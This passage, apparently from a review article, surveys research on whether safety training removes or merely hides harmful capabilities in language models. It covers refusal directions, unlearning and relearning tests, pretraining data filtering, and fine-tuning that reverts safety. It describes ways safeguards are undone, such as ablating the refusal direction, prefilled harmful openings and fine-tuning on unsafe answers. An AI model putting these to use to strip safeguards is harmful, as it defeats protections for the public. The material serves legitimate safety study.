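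They also measured what remains of the base model by counting the words to which it assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts there were about 45 such words at the start of the reply and 35 later on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless ones. Most were punctuation and formatting, so the later positions keep some of the base model's general habits rather than a hidden stock of dangerous vocabulary. Those habits seem to matter, because penalising the leftover words while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing cut the share of replies that continued a harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of ordinary ability.

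Some of the differences in the word counts may come from differences between Llama releases rather than from safety training, because Bach and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with an aligned version of Llama 3.

### Refusal as a small part of internal activity

Refusal also depends on only a small part of a model's internal activity. At each step, this activity is a long list of numbers, 1,024 in GPT-2 medium and several thousand in larger models. A direction is a fixed pattern across that list, which can be strong, weak or absent. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that refusal depended on one such direction in every model tested. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing, and artificially strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests.

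Later work found more structure. According to *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), refusal occupies a region with up to five dimensions, which is still very few out of several thousand. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to hateful requests and to questions too vague to answer, and found a distinct direction for each. But strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of features that all refusals share, with more specialised features affecting the wording.

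Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested whether a small control such as refusal is closely tied to the abilities it governs. The study used OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes copies from many stages of training. The model's representation of moral content was almost complete by the end of pretraining. Later training rotated it by about 40 degrees but left it just as readable. The refusal direction had only a weak forerunner in the base model (a similarity of 0.155, where 1 means identical). Disabling refusal cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero but changed accuracy on moral judgements by only two percentage points.

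This is roughly what functional antagonism would look like in a model. But moral judgement is not a harmful capability, and refusal was separate from it in only some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling refusal lowered accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while disabling random directions left it at about 75%. Disabling refusal would therefore make that model less cautious and also somewhat less competent, at least at this task.

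### Opposition that arises without safety training

Opposing components can also form during ordinary pretraining. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied one case in Pythia, a family of small open models with published copies from throughout training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once.

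Early in training, the models did worse than chance. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name only 32% of the time, even though its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving. A group of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the current position, caused this by copying the repeated name. The head that later suppresses that name was almost inactive, directing less than 1% of its attention to the name's second appearance. The figure was 85% a thousand training steps later and 93% by the end of training.

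Dahiya and Blondin then replaced the suppressing head's output in the fully trained models with its average, so the head no longer responded to the particular sentence. They also did the reverse, putting the mature head's parameters into the early model.

| Model size (parameters) | Early preference for the right name | Fall in preference after replacing the mature head | Accuracy after replacing it | Accuracy of the early model with the mature head |
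|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.753 | 2.66 | 78% | 69% |
| 410 million | −0.702 | 1.76 | 90% | 89% |
| 1 billion | −0.543 | 1.59 | 99% | 81% |

The preference is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one, and e raised to the preference gives the odds in favour of the right name. At a preference of −0.753, the wrong name is about twice as likely as the right one. A fall of 2.66 in the preference divides the odds by about 14, and a fall of 1.59 divides them by about 5.

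Losing the head therefore considerably weakened the models' preference for the right answer, but none went back to preferring the wrong name, because other parts of the network had come to support the right answer too. The models moved part of the way back towards their early behaviour, with no sign of overshoot. The fall in preference shows that the suppressing head had contributed much of the preference for the right answer, but not that the copying heads were still as strong as before. Dahiya and Blondin found a similar sequence in GPT-2 and OLMo models but did not establish the same mechanism there. They also don't know why copying develops first.

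### Does easy recovery prove that nothing was lost?

Safety training doesn't leave the harmful capability in place. It might damage the capability but leave enough related knowledge for the model to rebuild it quickly, much as someone who has half forgotten a language relearns it faster than a beginner learns it.

Recovering a harmful capability without new training is evidence that safety training left it in place, because the model can't have relearned it. Lee and colleagues restored toxic language this way, and disabling the refusal direction also requires no training. Recovery through fine-tuning on harmful examples is weaker evidence because the examples supply some of what comes back, although a hundred of them could hardly teach a model a whole field of chemistry.

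Most of these experiments count how often a model gives a harmful answer, and an automated judge may count a recipe that would never work. Suppose a base model gets 60 out of 100 difficult chemistry questions right, while a version with its safety training removed attempts all 100 but gets only 45 right. That version is fully willing to answer again but has not recovered all of the base model's capability. Distinguishing willingness from capability requires a test of the knowledge itself, as it does for methods that try to erase knowledge deliberately.

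### Newer models and broader training

A reasonable objection is that the best-known studies used small models and fairly simple training. Developers now train models in several stages and often teach them to reason about safety before answering, which could change more of the model.

More training stages don't reliably make a model safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) follows OLMo 3 through its training. On one set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the final conversational version 3.9% and the final reasoning version 7.6%. Preference training made both versions less safe than they had been after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then lowered both rates, but neither version became as safe as the conversational one had been after supervised fine-tuning alone. These figures measure behaviour, so they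 don't show how much of the harmful capability remains.

The safety of newer models still depends on the opening words of their replies. Bach and colleagues tested whether aligned models would continue a reply that had already begun harmfully. Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, did so 23% of the time, compared with 90% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 96% for Qwen-3-8B, from 2025.

A different training design can spread the change beyond a few opening words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before making a decision. The trained and untrained versions differed throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision. But they converged again after the decision, which suggests that the design moved and widened the safeguard without removing much of the harmful capability behind it.

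The most direct test of broader training is *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), which trained six small models to reason through safety policies, using examples from stronger reasoning models. When the trained models still gave unsafe replies, their internal activity stayed closer to that of the models they had started from. Generating eight replies and picking the one least like the starting model lowered the rate of unsafe replies by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. This method still helped after a further round of reinforcement learning.

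The unsafe behaviour had evidently survived the new training. However, the starting models, which the paper calls "base", had already learned to follow instructions, so the result doesn't show that the behaviour came from pretraining. Pathmanathan and Huang also trained only a small set of added parameters. This common method saves computing power but limits how much a model can change. The largest model they trained had 14 billion parameters. Long reinforcement learning that updates every parameter of a much larger model might alter more of the underlying capability, and their experiment can't rule that out.

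## Can a harmful capability be removed, and how would one know?

Developers can keep specific harmful knowledge out of a model, at least in the fairly small models that researchers have tested. They do this by controlling what the model learns during training, or by building a new model that never receives the knowledge. Erasing knowledge from a finished model has worked much less well. The usual methods lower the model's test scores, but most of the knowledge returns after a little further training, so these methods have counteracted the knowledge, as refusal training does, rather than removed it.

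### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training that aims to make a finished model lose particular knowledge. The developer assembles a forget set, which covers the knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set, which covers what it should keep. Gradient difference, one of the simplest methods, trains the model to minimise

L = −L_forget + αL_retain

Each term on the right is the usual prediction penalty on one of the two sets, and α sets the weight given to retention. The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. The penalty on that set has no upper limit, so without the second term, training could easily ruin the whole model.

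Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a model to shift its internal activity in certain layers towards a random direction when it processes text from the forget set, while keeping the activity close to what it was before on other text. Circuit breaking is similar, but it pushes the activity towards a direction at right angles to the original.

These methods can sharply cut scores on the forget set with little damage elsewhere. But a model could score low either because it has lost a fact or because it still stores the fact and no longer produces it, and both outcomes satisfy the training objective.

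### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if, apart from chance variation, the model's parameters would have ended up the same whichever year was correct. In symbols,

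I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ stands for the original parameters, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the correct answer. I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells you nothing about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with an attack. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The facts had little to do with each other, such as the years of different 20th-century events, so learning some of them wouldn't reveal the others. If the model recovers the facts it wasn't retrained on, it must have kept them through the unlearning.

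Most of the unlearned facts came back after retraining. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly in a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They retrained the models on 628 questions and tested them on 157. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Retraining still restored most of the dates even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%.

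The test doesn't always find hidden knowledge. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods, though still high for RMU. Knowledge a model has only just learned may be easier to erase. If so, experiments that teach a model made-up facts and then remove them will overstate how well unlearning works.

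They also checked that the test can detect knowledge that is still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the stored birthdays unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

A model could still pass the test without having lost any of the facts. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of each other, so it can't easily be applied to a skill such as programming.

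A variant of the test uses training data unrelated to the harmful capability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used circuit breaking to suppress a model's knowledge of biology related to weapons, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The suppression soon stopped working. General text could hardly have taught the model specialised virology, so this is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the model.

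Later work still gives reason to doubt that unlearning removes a capability. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues used RMU to suppress a small model's knowledge of biology, and only 50 steps of retraining restored it. In *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues still list unlearning among the methods intended to remove capabilities, but warn that it may leave traces from which the knowledge can re-emerge.

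### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, and unlearning lowers this to 30%. With four options per question, guessing would give 25%, so the knowledge appears almost gone. A tester then retrains the model on half of the facts, and its score on the other half rises to 75%.

The model has regained 45 of the 50 points it lost. If the two halves are independent, unlearning had hidden most of the knowledge rather than removed it. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would be 75/80, or 94%, assuming that the original model stays at 80% after the same retraining. This ratio slightly overstates recovery, because a model that guessed every answer would still have a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. Counting only the points above guessing gives 50/55, or 91%.

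The score of 75% isn't conclusive by itself. The retraining may have taught the model something about the untouched half, or made it better at multiple-choice tests. To find out, the tester needs to give the same retraining to a clean model, one trained from scratch in the same way but without the material.

| Model | Score before retraining | Score on the untouched half after retraining |
|---|---|---|
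| Original | 80% | 80% |
| Unlearned | 30% | 75% |
| Clean, if the halves are independent | 30% | 32% |
| Clean, if the halves are closely related | 30% | 70% |

If the clean model reaches only 32%, new learning explains very little of the recovery, and the other 43 points must come from knowledge the unlearned model still had. If it reaches 70%, most of the apparent recovery is new learning, and only 5 points are evidence of hidden knowledge.

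To test whether knowledge has been removed, the model should be compared with a clean model, meaning one that never learned it. The clean model shows how a model behaves without the knowledge, while the original model shows only how much knowledge there was to recover. The clean model is also needed to interpret relearning speed, because whether 50 steps of retraining is quick or slow depends on how long a model without the knowledge would take.

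Training a clean model is expensive, which is one reason the best-controlled experiments use small models. Deeb and Roger could use an ordinary model instead, because they tested invented birthdays that no model could have seen before. When they retrained this model on some of the birthdays, it never scored above 31.2% on the rest.

### Copying a clean model's behaviour

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether making a model behave like a clean one is enough for unlearning to succeed. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a clean model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the clean model's predictions in both languages until the two hardly differed.

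When both models were trained on Korean text, the bilingual model regained the language much faster than the clean one learned it. Models that had learned multiplication and division showed the same pattern. Two models can therefore give almost identical answers while one still has a capability that the other lacks, and ordinary questioning would not reveal the difference.

A third model started from random parameters and also learned to copy the clean model. It took about as long as the clean model to learn Korean. The third model had the same imitation training as the bilingual model but not its old parameters, so the hidden ability must have been in those parameters.

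### Training a fresh model on an unlearned model's outputs

Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs, and developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. In practice a developer has no clean model to copy, so Lee, Foote and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. The teacher still has the unwanted knowledge in its parameters but no longer shows it in its outputs, so a new student model has little chance to learn it.

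The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers did, and in some cases nearly as well as a clean model. How well a student resisted depended on its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher made with the best unlearning method scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. The teacher made with RMU scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less well.

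Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computing power. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version that damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is random noise of the kind used to start a new model, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each parameter keeps 40% of its old value and gains noise at 6% of the usual starting size. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it recovers at least 95% of the undamaged model's performance on the retain set, or has been through the pretraining data once.

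Damaging the model more makes the unwanted capability harder to relearn, but repairing the model then takes more computing power. At the strongest setting, the method made the model as resistant to relearning as a clean model, using 60% to 80% of the computing power needed to retrain from scratch. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering would require labels for all of it.

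Results were less impressive for Gemma-2-2B, a publicly available model with about 2 billion parameters. The method made knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons harder to relearn, but it lowered the score on a broad test of general knowledge by 4.88%, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, using text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. That's plausible, but we still don't know how much training a thorough repair of a realistic model would take.

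### Filtering the pretraining data

Filtering harmful material out of the training data prevents a model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power that training required, although Ji and colleagues had called filtering too expensive.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for terms on a list drawn from papers about potentially dangerous biology, and passes any document with fewer than two of them. This stage takes little compute and can handle more than 90% of the documents by itself. The second stage uses a small language model to check the remaining documents, and rejects those it classifies as too close to the unwanted topic. In a stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word list flagged, which came to 8.42% of the main pretraining collection.

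Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They measured the unwanted knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline.

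O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining had lasted less than a tenth as long. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, made no difference to the filtered models.

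This retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so computing costs would not stop a determined attacker from continuing. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to obtain, because the documents and questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce. But an attacker might not need material of that quality, and the researchers did not test how much less effective the attack would be with lower-quality material.

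Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because they could still read and reason about a subject they had not been trained on. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but none of the defences held when a model was both fine-tuned and given the text. How much this matters depends on the task, because a person who has the right passage can usually read it without help but may still need help to combine many passages or carry out a long procedure.

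Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data and found that, after safety training, the models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on that text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be abusive or obey a harmful request without specialized knowledge. Their explanation fits the results so far, but they proposed it after seeing those results, so it needs a separate test.

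The researchers also tried to replace true information with false by adding rewritten documents containing errors about biology to the training data. They expected this to protect the model further, but it gave no clear benefit over filtering. Fine-tuning the filtered models on these documents often raised their scores on the test, possibly because it made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

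### Confining knowledge to marked weights

A filter will miss some harmful documents. Gradient routing tries to reduce the harm from these mistakes by confining a kind of knowledge to a marked part of the model during training, then deleting that part. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking.

Before training, they set aside a few of the model's components for the unwanted subject. In their largest model, these were one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other internal units in each layer. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

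- For text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject, the whole model makes the prediction, but training changes only the marked weights.
- For text labelled as harmless, training switches the marked weights off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
- For everything else, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.

After training, the developer sets the marked weights to zero. Earlier versions of gradient routing blocked the training signal as it passed through the network, which also disturbed learning elsewhere. Selective gradient masking computes the full signal, then cancels the changes to the unmarked weights, which does less damage to the rest of the model.

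The method can work even when some documents are missed, because the marked weights specialise early in training. Once they handle most of the unwanted subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to change them too. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

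They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up about 137 million of the 3.7 billion tokens (3.7%). They measured how much biology text different models needed to match a model trained on everything. A weak filter left out only articles classed as biology, and a strict one also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn | Share of the original biology text |
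|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens | 9% |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens | 62% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens | 67% |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens | 67% |

The strictly filtered model never saw those articles and relearned just as fast, so 67% is about what to expect here when a capability is truly absent. The figure is below 100% because a model that already knows English and a good deal about the world needs less text to learn biology than a new model does. Removal therefore can't require that regaining a capability take about as much training as learning it for the first time. RMU falls far short of even the 67% figure.

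Selective gradient masking needed 5% to 6% more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. Whether it works at scale is a bigger uncertainty. Leakage into the unmarked weights fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but leading models are thousands of times larger. The tested models were also too small to test meaningfully for dangerous knowledge, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. They expect the method, like filtering, to be weak when a user supplies the information.

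### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. The company planned to let anyone download the model but did not want to make hacking much easier. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and the reinforcement-learning exercises but kept general programming skills.

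*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Leaving out the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and kept it from overtaking its open rival. But the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The new training could have added 57 points, and the cuts prevented fewer than 10 of them.

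Moonshot AI cut the material too late to remove what the model had already learned. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. PyTorchKR's summary for Korean developers, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), specifies that the company removed the material from the middle stage of training and from reinforcement learning. The added training could therefore still build on whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues, in contrast, filtered all their training data from the start.

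General ability probably explains much of the remaining score. Finding a flaw in a program requires understanding what the program does, so a model that gets much better at programming will also get better at finding flaws. The cuts may also have missed some relevant material. The published scores don't show how much each explanation contributes, or how quickly someone with the downloaded model could regain the missing 9.5 points. Measuring that speed would require a relearning test, with the uncut version's score as the target.

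### Limits of removal

Much dangerous knowledge also has good uses. The biology that someone could misuse to make a disease more harmful overlaps with the biology behind vaccines, and no filter can separate them cleanly. Shilov and colleagues point out that when the biology classifier from O'Brien and colleagues catches 98% of the unwanted documents, only 44% of the documents it rejects are unwanted. A more lenient filter would keep more of the harmless documents but let through more of the dangerous ones.

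How much general ability a model loses depends on how broad the removal is. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on standard tests, though they acknowledge that discarding so much text could have effects those tests don't measure. In the Wikipedia experiment, the strict filter removed more biology than the weak one but also made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A company that sells a model to doctors or chemists might find that unacceptable.

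Siddiqui and colleagues note that models can also rederive harmful information from harmless data, and that filtering has to find nearly every document that contributes to a capability. Rederivation is less of a problem for an arbitrary fact, such as a date, than for a method that follows from general principles. It will probably become a more serious problem as models get better at reasoning, and most of the evidence for successful removal comes from models that reason poorly.

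The relearning test measures whether a model behaves like a clean model, one that never saw the dangerous documents, so a model that has lost everything it learned from them will pass. But if the clean model can work out the same dangerous method from ordinary science, both models still have the capability, and the relearning test won't detect it. Detecting it requires testing what the clean model can do with plenty of time, tools and reference material.

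## When further training undoes safety training, where does the model end up?

Training an aligned model on harmful examples usually returns it to about the safety level of its base model. In the best-controlled experiment, this happened however long the safety training had lasted, with no sign of rebound. The model still keeps traces of its safety training, and it relearns safe behaviour faster than the base model learns it. Researchers disagree about why models revert, and their explanations imply different outcomes when the new training data are harmless.

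### Training as compression

Ji and colleagues explain the return with a theory they call elasticity. Their work won a best-paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

The theory starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program that compresses text saves space by giving short codes to whatever is likely to come next. With an ideal code, a word that a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Apart from the units, this equals the penalty in pretraining, so a model that gets better at predicting a dataset also gets better at compressing it.

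A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. Ji and colleagues represent a dataset as a tree in which each path is a possible text and each branch has a weight showing how common it is. They assume a model can learn the weights only down to a certain depth, which is greater for larger models. When a model learns from several datasets, each branch's weight is an average across them, with larger datasets counting for more. The pretraining dataset is much larger than the safety dataset, so it largely determines this average.

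### The elasticity theorem

The theorem involves a large pretraining dataset D₁, a small safety dataset D₂ and an even smaller dataset D₃ used for further training. Two ratios describe their sizes: k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is very large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is very small. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the pretraining data and the safety data, then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the amount of further training data grows, the model's fit to the safety data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

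Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 2 trillion tokens and then fine-tunes it on 10,000 safe answers of 200 tokens each. The safety data come to 2 million tokens, so k, the ratio of pretraining data to safety data, is 1 million. Further training could then wipe out the model's safety training without noticeably changing its general command of language.

The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and that they all follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters. In a Pareto distribution, a few items are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of their theory. A bigger limitation is that the theorem treats the model as having learned from all three datasets together, so the order of training makes no difference. In practice, the harmful fine-tuning comes last, and the most recent data often have an outsized effect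 on a neural network.

The direction of the changes is also unclear. A higher γ means better compression according to the paper's formula, but worse compression according to its explanation. If the explanation is right, further training worsens the model's fit to both datasets, and the model loses its safety training without moving towards its base model.

A project page from Peking University, where Ji and colleagues work, reverses the formula's sign and gives a different theorem. In that version, the fit to the pretraining data improves while the fit to the safety data worsens about k times as fast. This describes a return to the base model, but only on the assumption that the further training data resemble part of the pretraining data. Both versions have the same factor of k but differ on where the model ends up, so experiments have to settle the question.

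Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. A pull on the pair exerts the same force on both, and the softer spring stretches more. If one spring is 100 times as stiff as the other, it stretches only a hundredth as far. Dataset size plays the part of stiffness, and the part of the stretch goes to the change in KL divergence between the model's predictions and the dataset:

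F ∝ |D| · ΔD_KL

The spring comparison gives no reason to expect overshoot. A weight hanging on a real spring can swing past its resting point when released, but the springs in this comparison have no mass and are already at rest.

### The reversal experiments

To test the theory, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe answers. They then trained these versions on 100 to 2,000 unsafe answers and used a scoring model to rate the safety of each version's responses. They ran the same experiment with film reviews, training models to write positive reviews and then negative ones.

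Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their scores fell faster and they ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. This resembles a dose effect, in which a longer course of a drug leads to a larger rebound, but the heavily trained models may only have been approaching the same score faster. Ji and colleagues don't claim that any model levelled off at a worse score than its base model.

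The theorem also doesn't cover many of these runs. It applies only when l, the ratio of unsafe to safe examples, is far below 1, and l ranged from 0.01 to 2.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues tested whether moving a model back towards its base version is easier than moving it further away. They saved the model at three points during fine-tuning and collected answers from each version. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training penalty in all 27 comparisons, which covered three datasets and three models, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. The penalty also depends on how predictable the answers are, so it could have been lower because the earlier versions gave simpler or more uniform answers, which any model would learn more easily.

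The theory predicts that the effect grows with the amount of pretraining data. Ji and colleagues tested this with copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Copies with more pretraining lost their fine-tuned behaviour faster at first and more slowly later. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones showed the same pattern, and the effect was still present in a Qwen model with 72 billion.

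These results fit the theory, but larger and longer-trained models may simply learn faster from any new data. Some of the extra runs are consistent with this explanation. When Ji and colleagues reversed the order and trained models on negative reviews before positive ones, the larger models again changed faster.

### A return to the same level

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar reversal with a clearer baseline. For the baseline, they gave the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B some training on ordinary instructions, so that a model would not score badly just because it couldn't answer questions. They then trained these models on safe answers for different lengths of time before switching to unsafe ones. A separate model judged the responses to 1,000 harmful requests.

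Safety quickly fell to about the baseline no matter how long the safe training had lasted. The researchers repeated the experiment three times with different random samples of the data and got the same pattern.

This is evidence that the amount of safety training does not affect where the model ends up. If longer safety training caused a larger rebound, the models with the most safety training should have fallen furthest below the baseline. The two studies' results are compatible if safety training affects how fast a model returns but not how far it goes.

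But the baseline may not be a natural stopping point, because the final score depends partly on the training data and on when training stops.

In the other direction, Huang and colleagues trained models on harmful advice and then on good advice, and most of the harmful behaviour likewise disappeared within a few steps. Safe behaviour therefore isn't uniquely fragile, and a small amount of fine-tuning in either direction seems easy to reverse.

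### The two-force theory

Huang and colleagues explain these results by two competing forces. The simplest version of their theory assumes that the model answers in a single word and that training on one word doesn't affect the score of any other. Let π⁺ be the probability that the model gives a safe answer, and π⁻ = 1 − π⁺ the probability that it gives an unsafe one. Then π̃⁺ is each safe word's share of π⁺, and π̃⁻ is each unsafe word's share of π⁻.

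Fine-tuning changes each word's score in proportion to p − π, where p is how often the word appears in the new data and π is how often the model already produces it. Working out what this does to the probability of a safe answer gives, for one small step,

Δπ⁺ = ηπ⁺π⁻(F_drive + F_rebound)

F_drive = Σ(π̃⁺ − π̃⁻)p

F_rebound = −π⁺Σ(π̃⁺)² + π⁻Σ(π̃⁻)²

η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The factor π⁺π⁻ makes change slow when the model's answers are nearly all safe or nearly all unsafe, and fastest when they are evenly split between the two. The driving force is positive if the new data look more like the model's safe answers than its unsafe ones. The rebound force depends only on the answers the model already gives.

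The sums of squares measure how narrow those answers are. If the model always uses the same safe word, Σ(π̃⁺)² is 1. If it chooses equally among ten safe words, the sum is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1.

For example, a model might give safe answers 95% of the time and have 20 equally likely words as its unsafe answers, which makes Σ(π̃⁻)² equal to 0.05.

| Safe answers | Σ(π̃⁺)² | Calculation | Rebound force |
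|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed word | 1 | −0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.05 | −0.9475 |
| Ten equally likely words | 0.1 | −0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.05 | −0.0925 |

The push away from safe answers is about ten times as strong when the model has only one of them.

The formula does not include the base model, so two models that now give the same answers are subject to the same rebound force, even if one had a very harmful base model and the other a fairly safe one. Suppose the base model gave safe answers 40% of the time. The rebound force would push safety below that level, until π⁺ reaches about 5% with one fixed safe word or 33% with ten.

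These balance points depend on the mix of words within each kind of answer staying the same, which it wouldn't over a long run. Still, they show that the formula neither explains why the models returned to the baseline nor rules out overshoot.

The word "force" can also mislead, because a model's parameters don't change until someone trains it again, whereas a drug's after-effects develop even if the patient does nothing. Even further training would leave the model the same on average if the data consisted of its own answers, because p would then equal π and the two forces would cancel.

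The full theory covers answers of many words. It adds a matrix that records how training on one word in one context changes the score of another word elsewhere. The theory assumes that this matrix stays fairly stable during brief fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces directly in a large model, so they tested the theory's broader predictions.

### Narrow and varied safety data

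One prediction is that a model trained on narrow safety data will lose its safety faster. Huang and colleagues prepared four sets of safe answers to the same harmful requests. The narrowest set repeated the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The next used ten stock refusals. Another used answers written by a separate model. The most varied set rewrote those answers in ten styles, including playful, poetic and technical.

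Models trained on more varied answers started out safer. When the researchers compared models at the same level of safety, those trained on less varied answers lost that safety faster, whether the new data were unsafe or ordinary instructions.

The theory predicted this result, but other explanations fit it too. A model that has learned one fixed sentence may have learned little about which requests are harmful, and a small change to its opening words might be enough to undo the refusal. The researchers also trained and tested the models on the same set of requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether varied answers protect a model against new requests.

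The runs with ordinary instructions are also limited because those instructions came from the same dataset Huang and colleagues used to prepare the baseline models. Training on them again would bring a model closer to the baseline even if it had no tendency to return there.

### What earlier training leaves behind

The theory also predicts that a model will learn something faster if it has learned it before, an effect that Huang and colleagues call rehearsal priming. They trained models on safe answers, reversed the training with unsafe ones, and then returned to the safe answers. Each model began the last stage with a safety rate within half a percentage point of the baseline. Models that had received more safe training in the first stage became safe again faster.

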